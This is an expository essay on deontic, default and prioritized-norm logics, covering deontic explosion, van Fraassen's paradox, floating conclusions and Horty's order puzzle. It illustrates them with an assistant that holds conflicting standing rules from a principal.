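# Deontic, default and norm-revision logics for conflicting and changing commands

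## Standing rules, obligations and why ordinary logic fails on conflicting commands

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". Fourteenth-century philosophers noticed that "obligatory" relates to "permitted" much as "necessary" relates to "possible", and Leibniz used the same analogy, but the field became active only after the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright published a symbolic system in 1951. Logicians, legal theorists and computer scientists have since developed it, along with several rival formalisms, to work out what a body of rules requires of someone. Part of this work deals with rules that conflict or that their author later amends, suspends or cancels. This part is relevant to any agent that takes instructions over a long period, such as an official, a contractor or an AI system working for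 one user.

Suppose a principal (the person whose instructions an agent has to follow) gives an assistant two standing rules: "Never email clients after 6 pm" and "Answer every client within an hour." The assistant follows both for weeks, until a client writes with a question at 7 pm. The assistant has no phone number for this client, so any answer before 8 pm has to be an email, which the first rule forbids.

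### Norms and obligations

The wording of the two rules is the same at 7 pm as at 3 pm, but what they require changes, so logicians distinguish norms from obligations. A norm is the rule as issued, usually of the form "if a, then do x", and is either in force or not. An obligation is what the agent ought to do in a given situation, and it follows from the norms in force together with the facts. When a question arrives at 3 pm, the assistant has an obligation to answer by 4 pm, and the evening rule creates no obligation because its condition does not hold. At 7 pm both conditions hold, so the assistant has two obligations and cannot meet both.

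The clash also depends on facts outside the rules. If the file contained a phone number, the assistant could ring the client and satisfy both. Lou Goble's chapter in Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* defines a normative conflict as a situation in which an agent ought to do several things and can do each of them, but cannot do them all. Goble's example is Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of an important committee meeting. A principal who only checks whether two rules contradict each other will miss such conflicts, because they arise only when circumstances prevent the assistant from following both.

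Researchers debate how much weight to give the distinction between norms and obligations. The older approach describes obligations directly, in terms of ideal or preferred outcomes, and leaves the norms implicit. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) argue instead for putting explicit norms at the centre of the theory. This has an obvious advantage when rules change over time, because a principal cancels rules, and an agent that holds only a list of current obligations has no record of the rule being cancelled.

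### Reasoning with commands that are neither true nor false

Textbooks define a valid argument as one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. "Answer every client within an hour" is neither true nor false, so by this definition nothing follows from it. Yet people draw conclusions from commands all the time. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen 2006) quotes an example from the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen: love your neighbor as yourself; love yourself; therefore, love your neighbor. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas 2010) gives a more everyday example. A restaurant sign bars anyone who lacks a reservation or proper dress. You tell a well-dressed stranger not to go in without a reservation, and when she asks why, you reply that it follows from the sign. The conflict between the textbook definition and this everyday practice is Jørgensen's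 dilemma, which he published in the late 1930s.

One solution replaces truth with satisfaction. A command is satisfied when what it commands is the case, and command B follows from command A if nobody could satisfy A without also satisfying B. The Danish jurist Alf Ross objected that "Post the letter!" would then imply "Post the letter or burn it!", since anyone who posts the letter has also posted it or burned it. The second command seems to permit burning the letter.

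Another response is to apply truth to reports of commands and permissions instead of to the commands and permissions themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An official with the right authority creates a permission by saying this, while a passer-by only reports one, and the report can be true or false. Jörg Hansen, in another chapter of the handbook, concludes that there is no logic *of* imperatives, only a logic *about* them. He argues from usage that "John ought to read all of Nabokov's novels, therefore John ought to read *Pnin*" is normal English, while "John, read all of Nabokov's novels; I conclude from this: John, read *Pnin*!" is not. Usage seems weak evidence for so general a denial, but an agent that follows instructions only needs to be able to reason in the ordinary way about what its instructions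 require, which Hansen's proposal allows.

Logicians disagree about whether such reports obey the same laws as the norms they describe. Hilpinen thinks they do. He argues that when the proper authority issues a command, the utterance itself makes it true that the addressee ought to act, and a later report has the same content. The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin object that a legislator can issue two incompatible norms, in which case both reports are true. The office case supports them as far as record-keeping goes, because an assistant who writes down "required: answer by 8 pm" and "required: no email tonight" has made two accurate entries.

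### What standard deontic logic does with the conflict

Standard deontic logic is the field's benchmark system, although *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls the name a misnomer because logicians no longer treat the system as the standard. It adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic, where OA means "it ought to be that A".

- Aggregation: if OA and OB, then O(A ∧ B). Whoever ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
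- Inheritance: if A logically entails B, then OA entails OB.
- Axiom D: if OA, then not O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. OA is true when A holds in every world that is acceptable under the rules. Aggregation and inheritance follow directly from this definition. Axiom D holds because the system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world.

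Now let A stand for "the assistant emails the client before 8 pm". The evening rule gives O¬A. The one-hour rule gives OA only with a further step, from an obligation to answer to an obligation to use the only available means of answering. Most systems that can express necessity allow this step. It is less innocent than it looks. Hansen, adapting a case from Philippa Foot, sets out the same pattern with worse content: support your aged parents; you can support them only by robbing somebody; therefore, rob somebody. The principal in the office might likewise protest, "I never told you to email anyone at night." But suppose the step goes through, and take a version of the logic that has aggregation and inheritance but lacks axiom D. The derivation, which Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, give in outline, is short:

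1. OA (from the one-hour rule).
2. O¬A (from the evening rule).
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), from 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. A ∧ ¬A entails B, for any B whatever, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything.
5. OB, from 3 and 4 by inheritance.

If A and ¬A are both obligatory, then so is any statement B. For example, it follows that the assistant ought to delete the client list and also that it ought to keep it. Logicians call this deontic explosion. No world contains both A and ¬A, so no world is acceptable, and every statement is then trivially true in all acceptable worlds.

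Restoring axiom D does not block the derivation. From OA, axiom D yields ¬O¬A, which contradicts line 2. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the assistant could still derive every sentence of the language. A defender of D will reply that nobody should hold both premises because obligations cannot genuinely conflict, but that is an odd reply to someone who has just received both instructions. Dropping D does not by itself make room for the conflict either, if "ought" implies "can". Goble shows that line 3 would then imply that it is possible to both email the client and not email the client. Since this is not possible, the conflict is again ruled out.

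The most plausible defence of axiom D restricts it to what an agent ought to do all things considered. W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher, distinguished this from prima facie obligations, which hold other things being equal. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and comes upon the victims of a serious accident has prima facie obligations to keep the promise and to help the victims, but all things considered ought to help the victims. D may well be correct under this restriction, but the logic then describes the situation after somebody has settled the conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard deontic logic contains no mechanism for settling it.

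Other logicians keep the conflict and weaken the logic. They can give up aggregation, restrict inheritance, or adopt a non-classical logic in which contradictions do not entail everything. Each of these repairs stops the explosion but also blocks inferences from obligations unrelated to the conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if I visit Tom I hand over a letter from Jane. Under all three repairs, I can no longer conclude that I ought to hand over the letter. In the same way, one conflict about email would stop the assistant from drawing ordinary conclusions about the filing.

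A variant by Goble comes closer to what an agent needs. It lets an obligation pass to its consequences if the premises explicitly include permission to do the obligatory thing, which amounts to stating that no other obligation conflicts with it. Strasser and colleagues object that the user has to add these permissions by hand. In a complicated set of rules, the user may miss a conflict and add a permission that brings the explosion back. Their own adaptive logics treat each obligation as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise. Where the premises contain no conflict, these logics give exactly the same results as standard deontic logic. This is valuable for a long list of instructions because it limits the effect of a conflict, but it does not tell the assistant whether to send the email.

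Labeling each "ought" with its source doesn't help either. The labels keep what the law requires and what conscience requires out of the same formula, but both of the assistant's rules come from the same person.

### Rules that give way

The assistant's predicament seems less strange if the rules were meant to allow exceptions. A default rule applies when its condition holds, unless something stronger blocks it. Suppose "Answer every client within an hour" is a default rule. When a question arrives at 3 pm, the assistant ought to answer by 4 pm. When one arrives at 7 pm and the evening rule is stronger, the evening rule blocks the one-hour rule, and the assistant ought to wait until morning. The one-hour rule stays in the rule base, the list of explicitly stated rules, and applies again the next day.

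In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, but in reasoning with default rules it can. For example, the assistant may conclude from a client's question alone that it should answer within the hour, but that conclusion no longer follows once the assistant adds the time of day to its premises. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In 2013, Broersen and colleagues listed as an open question whether tools built for non-monotonic reasoning in general are suitable for obligations and permissions.

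A priority is a ranking that determines which of two conflicting rules is stronger and therefore prevails. Three grounds for this ranking recur in law and computing.

Recency favours the later rule. If the principal issued the evening rule in March and the one-hour rule in June, the assistant answers. Specificity favours the narrower rule, but it gives no result here because one rule covers every email to a client after six, the other covers every client question at any hour, and neither set of occasions contains the other. A third instruction, "Answer questions about the merger at any hour", would be narrower than the one-hour rule but would still only overlap with the evening rule. Rank favours the rule from the higher authority, so it can't decide between two rules from the same principal unless the principal has marked one as more important. Without that marking, the assistant can settle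 this conflict only by recency, which requires it to have kept the dates.

When no priority applies, the assistant can rely on what holds under every way of settling the conflict (the skeptical consequences) or act on what holds under at least one (the credulous consequences). The principal can also change the rules. Goble sets this option aside and studies conflicts at a single moment, but in practice it is often the best one. It need not mean deleting a rule, since, as Broersen and colleagues point out, a new norm may call for modifying existing ones where a new belief would call for a retraction. For example, the rule "Never email clients after 6 pm, except to answer a question" would have prevented the assistant's conflict.

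### Four questions for any system of rules

Formal systems for conflicting and changing commands differ in notation and scope. Four questions identify the differences that matter to someone who wants to use one to specify an agent.

Storing tonight's verdict may be enough for tonight, but an assistant who keeps only the note "no email" cannot tell next week which rule produced it, when the principal issued it, or which other rule that rule displaced.

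A system may settle a conflict by date, scope, rank or a fixed procedure, or it may just report the conflict and stop. It also matters whether the system works out the ranking itself or needs someone to supply it.

*What does a removal do?* Suppose the principal withdraws the evening rule. The assistant has to know whether last Tuesday's late email still counts as a breach, and whether night-time email is still banned because another rule implies the ban. Logicians have a general theory of such changes. Contraction removes a statement so that it no longer follows from what remains, and revision adds a statement and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent. The theory was designed for beliefs and may not fit norms.

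The framework leaves the interpretation of commands to someone's judgement. No logic determines whether a text message counts as an email, or whether a principal who demanded quick answers also wanted them at night. Someone has to decide these questions before the derivation starts, and if the system doesn't specify who, the agent will end up deciding.

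## Two equally ranked commands that cannot both be obeyed

Suppose the principal sent both office rules in a single message and marked neither as more important. Then recency, specificity and rank do not determine which rule to follow. At 7 pm the assistant has three commands: email the client before 8 pm (p), do not email the client before 8 pm (¬p), and file today's invoices (q). The invoices have nothing to do with the email, so an acceptable account of the conflict should still require the assistant to file them.

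### Maximal consistent subsets

One way to treat such a list is to find the largest parts of it that the assistant could obey in full. A subset of the commands is consistent if a single course of events could satisfy every command in it. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any other command from the list would make it inconsistent. For the commands p, ¬p and q, the maximal consistent subsets are {p, q} and {¬p, q}, because p and ¬p conflict with each other but q is compatible with either.

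Each of the two is one way to resolve the conflict, so a skeptical consequence must follow from both, and a credulous consequence must follow from at least one. In the table, r stands for any unrelated act, such as deleting the client list.

| Statement | Follows from {p, q} | Follows from {¬p, q} | Skeptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | no | no | yes |
| ¬p | no | yes | no | yes |
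| q | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p ∧ q | yes | no | no | yes |
| p ∧ ¬p | no | no | no | no |
| r | no | no | no | no |

Neither reading makes r obligatory, so both avoid deontic explosion. The credulous list contains p and ¬p but not p ∧ ¬p, so it violates aggregation. The skeptical list satisfies aggregation, inheritance and axiom D, but only because it leaves out both p and ¬p.

The result also depends on how the principal divides the commands. Suppose the message had contained "Email the client and file the invoices" as one command, p ∧ q, alongside ¬p. The maximal consistent subsets are now {p ∧ q} and {¬p}. The second doesn't require filing the invoices, so filing them is no longer a skeptical consequence. Only the weaker "either don't email the client or file the invoices" still follows. An assistant that keeps a rule base therefore has to decide where one command ends and the next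 begins, and that decision can remove an obligation that nobody disputed.

### Van Fraassen's account and the alternative-service test

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an account of this kind in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973). Each possible course of events has a score, which is the set of commands in force that it satisfies. "It ought to be that A" is true if some course of events with A has a score that is not contained in the score of any course of events without A. In the office case, emailing and filing has the score {p, q}. No course of events without the email satisfies both commands, so Op is true. O¬p and Oq are true by the same reasoning. The formula Or is false, because every course of events in which the assistant deletes the client list has the same score as one in which it does not. For a finite list of commands, van Fraassen's "ought" coincides with the credulous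 reading.

A logic for conflicting commands must avoid explosion and also let people combine commands to reach new conclusions. The usual test case appears in Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative public service, and his religion requires him not to fight. Smith therefore ought to perform alternative public service. Nair points out that this conclusion depends on both the law and the religion, so a logic that kept legal and religious "oughts" apart could not derive it. The same pattern is common in offices, where "phone or email the client" and "do not email" together require a phone call.

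Let F stand for "Smith fights" and S for "Smith serves". With unlimited aggregation, O(F ∨ S) and O¬F give O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F), which is equivalent to O(S ∧ ¬F), and inheritance then gives OS. But unlimited aggregation also combines Op with O¬p, which brings back the explosion. The natural remedy is consistent aggregation, which combines two obligations only if their contents are consistent. This allows the step to O((F ∨ S) ∧ ¬F) but not the step to O(p ∧ ¬p).

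The remedy does not work by itself, as van der Torre and Tan (2000) show in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*. They call the difficulty van Fraassen's paradox:

1. Op (email the client).
2. O(p ∨ r), from 1 by inheritance (email the client or delete the client list).
3. O¬p (do not email the client).
4. O(¬p ∧ r), from 2 and 3 by consistent aggregation, since (p ∨ r) ∧ ¬p is consistent.
5. Or, from 4 by inheritance.

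The assistant ought to delete the client list after all. Any statement except a contradiction can take the place of r. Strasser and colleagues treat this as a separate form of explosion and list even weaker forms, including one in which, for every statement B, either B or its negation becomes obligatory.

Step 4 has the same form as the good inference about Smith, but its disjunction has a different source. Smith's country issued "fight or serve" as a command, whereas "email or delete" is only a weakened version of "email". Van Fraassen's semantics distinguishes the two cases because it starts from the commands. If the commands are F ∨ S and ¬F, OS is true. If they are F and ¬F, then O(F ∨ S) and O¬F are both true and OS is false. An assistant that stored only the derived obligations O(F ∨ S) and O¬F could not tell the two situations apart. Van Fraassen asked whether a logic of ought-statements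 alone could capture the distinction, or whether it needs "a language in which we can talk directly about the imperatives", and left the question open.

Van der Torre and Tan answer it by fixing the order of the steps. Their logic has two obligation operators. Obligations of the first kind allow consistent aggregation but no weakening. Any of them can be turned into an obligation of the second kind, which allows weakening but no further aggregation. Smith's inference is allowed because it aggregates before it weakens, but the derivation about the client list is blocked at step 2 because it has to weaken first. The same ordering also blocks a well-known puzzle about what someone ought to do after breaking a rule (Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently), which is some evidence that the ordering is more than a fix for one paradox. Strasser and colleagues find it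 odd to need two "oughts" and a ban on taking steps in the wrong order, and they note that Van der Torre and Tan admit this.

Nair turns the paradox into a short general proof that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. The proof applies to any consequence relation that is monotonic, as classical logic is, and satisfies cut, which lets a conclusion already drawn serve as a premise for the next step. Suppose that Oa yields O(a ∨ b) (the weakening step), and that O(a ∨ b) together with O¬a yields Ob (Smith's inference). By monotonicity, both inferences still hold when Oa and O¬a are both among the premises. Cut then chains them, so Oa and O¬a yield Ob for any b, which is the explosion.

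The two-phase logic avoids the problem because its conclusions use a different operator from its premises and cannot be reused as premises. Nair wants "ought" to mean the same thing in premises and conclusions, and the two-phase logic does not meet that standard. Others give up monotonicity. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, present a logic that aggregates obligations "as much as possible" and agrees with standard deontic logic when no obligations conflict. Giving up monotonicity seems a small loss for an agent that receives new instructions every week, since a new instruction often ought to overturn an old conclusion.

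### Commands as default rules

The philosopher John Horty rebuilt van Fraassen's account with default logic, which Raymond Reiter designed in 1980 to draw plausible conclusions from incomplete information. A default rule has three parts: a condition, a consistency check and a conclusion. The command p becomes a default without a condition, so we conclude p if it is consistent with everything concluded so far. A standing rule keeps its condition. For example, if a client has asked a question, and answering within the hour is consistent with everything concluded so far, we conclude that the assistant answers within the hour.

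An extension is a set of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as possible. In the office case, the consistency check blocks ¬p if p is added first, and blocks p if ¬p is added first. It allows q either way, so the two extensions are the closures of {p, q} and {¬p, q}.

Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, compares three ways of drawing conclusions from several extensions. A reasoner can pick one extension arbitrarily, accept whatever appears in at least one, or accept only what appears in all of them. He regards the first as a sensible policy that people often follow. But it cannot define what follows from the defaults, because different reasoners, or the same reasoner on different days, may pick different extensions. The second produces a peculiar set of beliefs that can include a statement and its negation but not their conjunction.

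The second policy looks less peculiar when applied to commands. Writing OA whenever A appears in some extension gives van Fraassen's logic, in which Op and O¬p both hold as accurate accounts of what the principal has demanded. The third policy gives the skeptical "ought", under which only Oq holds. Both versions pass the alternative-service test, because "fight or serve" and "do not fight" are jointly consistent and every extension contains "serve". An unrelated conflict about email elsewhere on the list does not affect this result.

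A new command affects the two readings differently. If the principal had first sent only p and q, both readings would have required the email. When ¬p arrives, the credulous reading keeps Op and adds O¬p. The skeptical reading drops Op, although the principal has not cancelled anything. If the principal later withdraws ¬p, Op comes back, provided that the assistant kept p in the rule base when it dropped Op.

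### Floating conclusions

Sometimes every way of resolving a conflict supports the same conclusion, but for different reasons. Suppose the assistant finds two undated notes from the principal. One reads "Send the contract by courier, not by email" and the other "Send the contract by email, not by courier". Each note by itself is a maximal consistent subset, and each implies that the contract should be sent. "Send the contract" is therefore a skeptical consequence, although a different note supports it in each subset. Logicians call this a floating conclusion.

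Horty doubts that a skeptical reasoner has to accept such conclusions. In his main example, a man's dying parents have half a million dollars each. His brother writes that the father's money will go to the brother and the mother's to the man. His sister writes that the mother's money will go to the sister and the father's to the man. Both siblings have always been reliable, and on either account the man inherits half a million. He must decide whether to put down a large deposit on a yacht, which he will lose if no inheritance comes. Most people Horty presented the case to were suspicious of the conclusion that the man will inherit. At least one sibling is wrong, so perhaps both are, in which case the brother will get the father's money and the sister will get the mother's. Horty also argues, more modestly, that if hearing from the sister reduces the man's confidence at all, then a floating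 conclusion is less secure than one that a single unopposed argument supports, and a cautious reasoner may accept the latter kind but not the former.

To reject floating conclusions, a reasoner has to compare the arguments in the extensions, not just the statements they lead to. Standard default logic discards the arguments, so it automatically accepts the conclusion about the inheritance. An assistant would also need a record of which note led to which conclusion.

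Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replies that examples like the yacht do not show the pattern to be invalid, because they contain an unstated default, such as that witnesses who contradict each other lose their credibility. Once stated, the default defeats both arguments, and no floating conclusion remains. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, find this reply incomplete because it does not explain why only some cases of the same form contain a hidden default. They borrow two cases from Horty. In one, Mary's spouse lives in Toronto and her job is in Vancouver, so she probably lives in one of the two cities. In the other, Carol's spouse and job are in two suburbs of Washington, and she may well live between them.

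They propose accepting a floating conclusion unless there is a plausible compromise from which it does not follow, or the conflict damages the credibility of the sources as a whole. They also consider whether desires and intentions differ from beliefs. Susan wants to study in Amsterdam because her boyfriend is there, and in Utrecht because her best friend is there. Housing will be hard to find in either city. Her desires don't cancel each other out as two contradictory forecasts might, so it still follows that she will have trouble finding housing. Schuster and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because people also accept some floating conclusions that rest on beliefs alone.

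The case for accepting the floating conclusion, that the contract should be sent, is fairly strong. The principal's notes are instructions as well as evidence, and an assistant that uses either method obeys one of them, while an assistant that sends nothing disobeys both. A compromise such as delivering the contract by hand would still involve sending it. The second ground for rejection is more worrying, because two contradictory notes may mean that the principal was still undecided about the whole deal, and a contract is hard to take back.

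The way the assistant records the notes matters here too. If it splits them into four commands (use the courier, don't email, email, don't use the courier), there are four maximal consistent subsets, and the floating conclusion disappears because in one of them the assistant neither emails the contract nor uses the courier. Horty considers the same move in the yacht example and dismisses it as "wishful formalization", since it adjusts the input to get the desired output. He is right about a logician who already knows which answer is wanted. But an assistant that has to record a note before it knows of any conflict could reasonably choose either the split or the unsplit form.

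Legislators can settle the matter by making a rule. In an example from Schuster and colleagues, police stop a man with stolen jewellery in his car, and he claims to have bought it. Theft and buying stolen goods are both crimes. By their account, a German court may convict him of whichever carries the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed. A principal could give an assistant a similar rule for floating conclusions, perhaps accepting them only for minor, reversible acts.

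### Whether real oughts conflict

Many moral philosophers would object that this apparatus rests on a mistake. Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson, David Brink and others hold that obligations can conflict when they are understood as claims or considerations, but that what someone ought to do all things considered cannot. The all-things-considered "ought" answers the question of what to do, and "email and do not email" does not answer it. Brink adds that if two obligations are equally strong and nothing outweighs either, the agent has an all-things-considered obligation to fulfil one or the other.

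Those who think obligations can really conflict point to what remains of the unmet obligation after a choice. Strasser and colleagues recall the student who told Jean-Paul Sartre that he felt obliged both to join the fight against Nazi Germany and to stay with his ill mother. Whichever he chose, he would have failed someone. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Discovering that two beliefs conflict gives a person reason to give one up, but an obligation that goes unmet in a moral conflict can persist as regret or as a duty to make amends.

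The objection does not apply to van Fraassen's semantics if its "ought" describes commands or reasons rather than final verdicts. Principals clearly do issue incompatible commands. Nair points out that everyone agrees reasons can conflict too, and that Smith's inference sounds just as good with "there is a reason to" in place of "ought". Someone who denies that obligations conflict therefore still has to explain how to combine reasons without explosion. This reply seems sufficient to justify the logic, but it implies that credulous oughts are only inputs to a decision. An agent could not follow a specification that treated each of them as an order to act.

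Brink's view of ties is close to the skeptical reading. It implies a useful obligation for the two notes, to send the contract one way or the other, but for p and ¬p it implies only "email or do not email", which the assistant will satisfy whatever it does.

### Acting on the two readings at 7 pm

Under the skeptical reading, the assistant files the invoices and has no obligation either way about the email. If it does nothing about the email until 8 pm, it has obeyed the evening rule and broken the one-hour rule, though neither outcome followed from the logic. Doing nothing always favours a prohibition over a conflicting command to act, which matters to a designer who picks the skeptical reading for its caution.

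Under the credulous reading, the assistant has an obligation to email and an obligation not to. It may email on Monday and refrain on Tuesday in identical circumstances, so the principal could not predict its behaviour. The principal also could not fault it for acting without an instruction, because it can cite a command for either choice.

Neither reading determines when the assistant should ask the principal. Comparing them helps identify what to ask about, because the rule base leaves unsettled any command that is a credulous but not a skeptical consequence, as p and ¬p each are. But the extensions don't show how harmful a late answer would be, whether the principal is reachable at 7 pm, or how many such questions the principal will tolerate in a week. Whoever specifies the agent has to supply a separate rule for when to ask.

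## Three officers' orders and the ranking of conditional commands

If the principal had ranked the evening rule above the one-hour rule, the assistant could have settled the 7 pm conflict without asking anyone. In default logic, a ranking settles conflicts by removing extensions. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. One default is that Quakers are pacifists, and another is that Republicans are not. Without a ranking there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. If the Quaker default has priority, only the first remains. The case is simple because neither default affects whether Nixon is a Quaker or a Republican. A ranking is harder to apply when obeying one rule makes the condition of another true.

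The standard example is Horty's order puzzle. Corporal O'Reilly takes orders from three officers. A captain, who dislikes the cold, orders him to turn the heating on in winter. A major, who wants to save energy, orders him not to open the window in winter. A colonel, who dislikes being too warm and doesn't care about energy, orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and the colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain.

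O'Reilly can obey any two of these orders but not all three. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three procedures from the literature, which it calls Greedy, Reduction and Optimization. Each leads O'Reilly to break a different order.

| Outcome | Order O'Reilly breaks | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Heating on, window shut | the colonel's | Greedy |
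| Heating on, window open | the major's | Reduction |
| Heating off, window shut | the captain's | Optimization |

### Defaults with priorities

In *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018) define a prioritized default theory as a triple ⟨Φ, Δ, ≺⟩. Φ is a finite set of facts, Δ is a finite set of default rules, and ≺ is a partial order on the rules, where δ₁ ≺ δ₂ means that δ₁ has the higher priority. Because the order is partial, it can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Each rule has a condition, a consistency check and a conclusion, as in Reiter's logic. Let Δ′ be the rules the reasoner has applied so far.

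- Δ′ triggers a rule if the facts and the conclusions of Δ′ together imply the rule's condition.
- Δ′ blocks a rule if adding the rule's conclusion would contradict its own consistency check or that of a rule in Δ′.
- A rule is enabled if Δ′ triggers it and does not block it, and no other unused rule of higher priority also meets these two requirements.

The reasoner builds an extension by starting with no rules applied and applying enabled rules one at a time until none is enabled. The extension consists of the facts and the conclusions of the applied rules. Every theory has at least one extension under this definition. It may have several if the order leaves conflicting rules unranked, and then the skeptical and credulous readings apply as before.

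In the puzzle, w stands for "it is winter", h for "the heating is on" and o for "the window is open", and (a, x) means "if a, then do x". The captain's order is (w, h) with rank 1, the major's is (w, ¬o) with rank 2, and the colonel's is (h, o) with rank 3. A higher number means a higher rank, and the only fact is w. An order passes the consistency check if its conclusion is compatible with everything concluded so far.

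### Applying the highest-ranked order first

The definition above already amounts to a procedure, and on these three orders it gives the same result as Greedy. An earlier logic by the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka works in a similar way. Brewka (1994), in *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic*, describes it as one in which an ordering of the defaults controls how extensions are generated. For O'Reilly, the steps are:

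1. Winter triggers the captain's and the major's orders. Nothing yet triggers the colonel's, because h is neither a fact nor a conclusion.
2. The major's order ranks higher than the captain's, so it comes first and gives ¬o.
3. The captain's order is now the only enabled one, and it gives h.
4. The conclusion h triggers the colonel's order, but ¬o blocks it.

The extension contains h and ¬o, so O'Reilly turns the heating on and keeps the window shut, which breaches the colonel's order, the highest-ranking of the three. Cassano and colleagues' rationale for this kind of result is that a rule should not enter an extension if its entry depends on lower-priority rules. The condition of the colonel's order is met only because of the captain's order. If the colonel's order entered the extension, the captain would therefore be helping to displace an order from the major, who outranks him.

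This is a reasonable view of authority, but it lets the answer change after O'Reilly acts. Suppose he turns the heating on and then goes through his orders again. Because h is now a fact, the colonel's order applies from the start, ranks highest and requires him to open the window. An assistant that plans its whole day in the morning would keep the window shut, while one that consults its rule base before each act would open it.

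### Guessing an outcome and checking it

Brewka and Thomas Eiter later proposed the approach that Liao and colleagues call Reduction. The reasoner guesses a set of conclusions and selects every order whose condition is in that set or among the facts. It then removes the conditions and applies the selected orders by their original ranks, highest first. If the result is identical to the guess, the guess is an extension.

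- *Guess {h, o}.* All three conditions hold, which leaves the unconditional orders h, ¬o and o with ranks 1, 2 and 3. The reasoner adds o first, which blocks ¬o, and then adds h. The result is {h, o}, so the guess passes.
- *Guess {h, ¬o}.* The same three orders apply and again give {h, o}, so the guess fails.
- *Guess {¬o}.* The colonel's order drops out because h is not in the guess. The other two give {h, ¬o}, so this guess fails as well.

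No other guess passes, so O'Reilly turns the heating on and opens the window. Brewka and Eiter justify this with a general principle. If two outcomes rest on the same rules, except that one uses a higher-ranked rule where the other uses a lower-ranked one, the outcome with the lower-ranked rule should not be preferred. Greedy's outcome rests on the captain's and the major's orders, while this one rests on the captain's and the colonel's, so the principle rules out Greedy's. Horty's own theory gives the same answer. A stronger rule defeats a conflicting weaker one whenever the stronger rule's condition holds in the outcome under consideration, so the colonel's order defeats the major's in any outcome with the heating on.

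The principle is a strong argument against Greedy's answer, but it doesn't rule out leaving the heating off, because that outcome doesn't depend on the captain's order.

The check also accepts circular support. Liao and colleagues give an abstract example with four rules, which can be restated as orders. The captain orders the heating on and the major orders it off. The colonel orders O'Reilly to post a guard at the boiler whenever the heating is on, and a general, who outranks them all, orders the heating on whenever there is a guard at the boiler. If O'Reilly guesses that the heating is on and the guard is posted, the general's order applies and outweighs the major's, so the guess passes. If he guesses that the heating is off, neither the general's order nor the colonel's applies, and the major's order outweighs the captain's, so this guess passes too. There are two extensions even though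 no two orders have the same rank. In the first, the heating is on because of the guard, who is there only because the heating is on.

Sometimes no guess passes. If the captain orders the radio on and the colonel orders it off whenever it is on, the guess "on" leads to "off" and the guess "off" leads to "on". An agent using this procedure would need a separate instruction for such cases.

### Obeying as many orders as possible from the top down

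The third procedure comes from Jörg Hansen, who asks which orders someone can obey together. *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen, 2007) calls a set of conditional imperatives obeyable if the facts are consistent with a situation in which every imperative whose condition holds has its demand met. In Liao and colleagues' version, the reasoner goes down the ranking and keeps each order unless it would make the demands of the kept orders inconsistent with each other or with the facts.

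1. The colonel's order demands nothing while the heating is off, so O'Reilly keeps it.
2. The major's order demands ¬o, which is consistent with the facts, so he keeps it too.
3. The captain's order would bring about h, and the colonel's order would then demand o. Since this contradicts ¬o, O'Reilly drops the captain's order.

The kept orders give only ¬o. If O'Reilly obeys both, the heating stays off, since turning it on would oblige him to open the window, but "turn the heating off" is not among the conclusions. Liao and colleagues mention that someone might read this further command into the colonel's order, but they set such readings aside because their procedures use only explicitly issued norms.

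Hansen has a more general reason for not deriving the further command. In classical logic, "if a, then x" is equivalent to "if not x, then not a". If conditional commands worked the same way, "If the police stop you, show your driving licence" would absurdly imply that someone without a licence has a duty to make sure that the police don't stop them. Hansen therefore doesn't treat a conditional command as a command to make the conditional statement true. He uses the conditional statements only to test which commands a person can obey together.

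### Drinking and driving

Intuitions about the order puzzle are not very firm, perhaps because it matters little whether a room is warm. Hansen gives an example of the same form whose answer seems clearer to him. You are invited to a party. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink anything. Your best friend asks you to drive if you go, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink together if you go. Your mother's instructions matter most to you and the acquaintance's least. Your friend drove last time, so it is your turn, and you can enjoy a party without a drink. You decide to go to the party.

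The party corresponds to winter, the drink to the heating and driving to the shut window. Under Greedy you drive, because your friend outranks the acquaintance, and then you have the drink, which is what your mother forbade. Under Reduction you have the drink and don't drive, letting down your best friend for an acquaintance. Under Optimization you drive, and you refuse the drink if you follow both of the instructions you have kept. Hansen thinks it "quite clear" that this is what you must do.

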